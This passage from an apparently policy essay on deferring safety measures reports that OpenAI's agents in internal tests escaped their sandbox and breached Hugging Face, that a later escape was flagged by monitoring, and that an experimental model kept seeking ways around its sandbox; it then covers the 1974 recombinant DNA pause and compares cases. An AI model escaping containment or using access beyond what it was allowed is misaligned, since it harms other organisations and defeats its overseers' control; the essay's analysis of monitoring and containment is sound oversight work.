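The 20 percent estimate for monitoring dates from August 2026 and describes a newer system, so it is only a guide to what monitoring would have cost in June. If, for illustration, cleaning up a breach costs OpenAI as much as 100 such tests, monitoring pays for itself if it prevents one breach in every 500 tests. This calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to replace credentials, strengthen its systems and hire forensic specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. Even METR's short investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

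OpenAI tried to show that monitoring would have worked by replaying the recorded activity through its new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test overstates how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June someone received an alert and let the run continue.

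The September escape is better evidence, since the monitoring had to catch something new. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Detection had clearly improved, but containment failed again. OpenAI could have closed the escape route after July, but it cut off live internet access only after this second incident. Its reason for keeping some connections was practical and probably sincere, but it should have had its agents attack those connections before relying on them.

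According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, OpenAI acted on this kind of warning in a separate case in 2026, when it paused staff use of an experimental model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox. The company fixed the weaknesses before resuming limited use.

METR's investigation supports the account of what the agents did, though METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the records and probably missed a small part of the activity. METR didn't examine OpenAI's response or planned fixes, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Much of that account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but an outside investigator might have found other warnings or asked why the on-call staff made the choice they did.

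### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that combines genes from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread or cause disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

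The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab gave them an alternative to a halt, even though they did not yet have good evidence that the work was safe.

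The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules delayed some scientists much longer than the pause had. Researchers who wanted to copy genes from tumour viruses needed high-security laboratories that few had, and many waited until looser rules took effect in 1979. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while residents reviewed it. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing to copy the rat insulin gene used material that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the result and repeated the work.

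Human insulin, the biggest early benefit, still arrived fairly soon. Scientists made it in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. It might have come earlier without the rules, but nobody can say by how much.

Evidence led the NIH to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research. Specialists concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. Experiments on mice then showed that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes were far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments no longer needed special precautions.

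James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it as an overreaction, but he was judging by the outcome. Given what scientists knew in 1974, a seven-month pause was a modest sacrifice for time to design precautions, and they used the time to do that. Watson has a stronger case against the later rules, which kept cancer researchers waiting while no evidence of danger appeared.

Asilomar resembles the AI case in that the people closest to the work raised the alarm before any disaster, and rivals were competing for discoveries. Most of the differences make AI the harder case. Berg's group could name the experiments it wanted to stop, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its rules, but private investors pay for most frontier AI. Scientists could also breed bacteria that couldn't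 survive outside the laboratory, and bacteria don't look for ways to escape, as OpenAI's agents in effect did. So Asilomar is good evidence that a short, specific pause can lead to workable rules, but weak evidence that AI companies could manage a long one.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Reason for waiting or acting | Did evidence arrive? | Was the measure ready? | Cost and saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
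| EU high-risk duties | Standards were not ready | Standards bodies missed their date | The law was, but not the standards | Companies save or postpone spending; the public waits at least a year |
| Colorado's AI Act | Cost to business | No, because nobody had to comply | Legislators replaced it | Companies avoid one duty; people lose a protection |
| California's SB 1047 | Wrong target, too little evidence | Yes, within nine months | A weaker law was | A year's delay; several requirements lost |
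| OpenAI's safeguards for internal tests | Accurate measurement, other work seemed riskier | Yes, but leaders missed much of it | Monitoring was; isolation was not | Some computing and effort saved; a breach at another company |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Unknown risk of disease | Mostly after the pause | Yes, within seven months | Some research delayed; time to design precautions |
| Year-2000 repairs | Known fault with a fixed date | Yes, in testing | Mostly | Very large spending, some of it unnecessary; many failures prevented |

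Six cases cannot show how often deferral goes wrong. They are also famous cases, and the Hugging Face breach is famous because the warnings before it came true. Judging whether the on-call staff made an unreasonable choice on June 27 would require seeing all the other alerts that OpenAI's staff decided not to act on, including those that led to nothing. Companies rarely publish such records. An auditor with access to them could learn more about a company's judgment from a year of ordinary alerts than from a single serious incident.

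A single case can still disprove a claim that something always or never happens. Colorado's Act shows that a postponed law does not always take effect as written, and the recombinant DNA pause shows that a pause can end.
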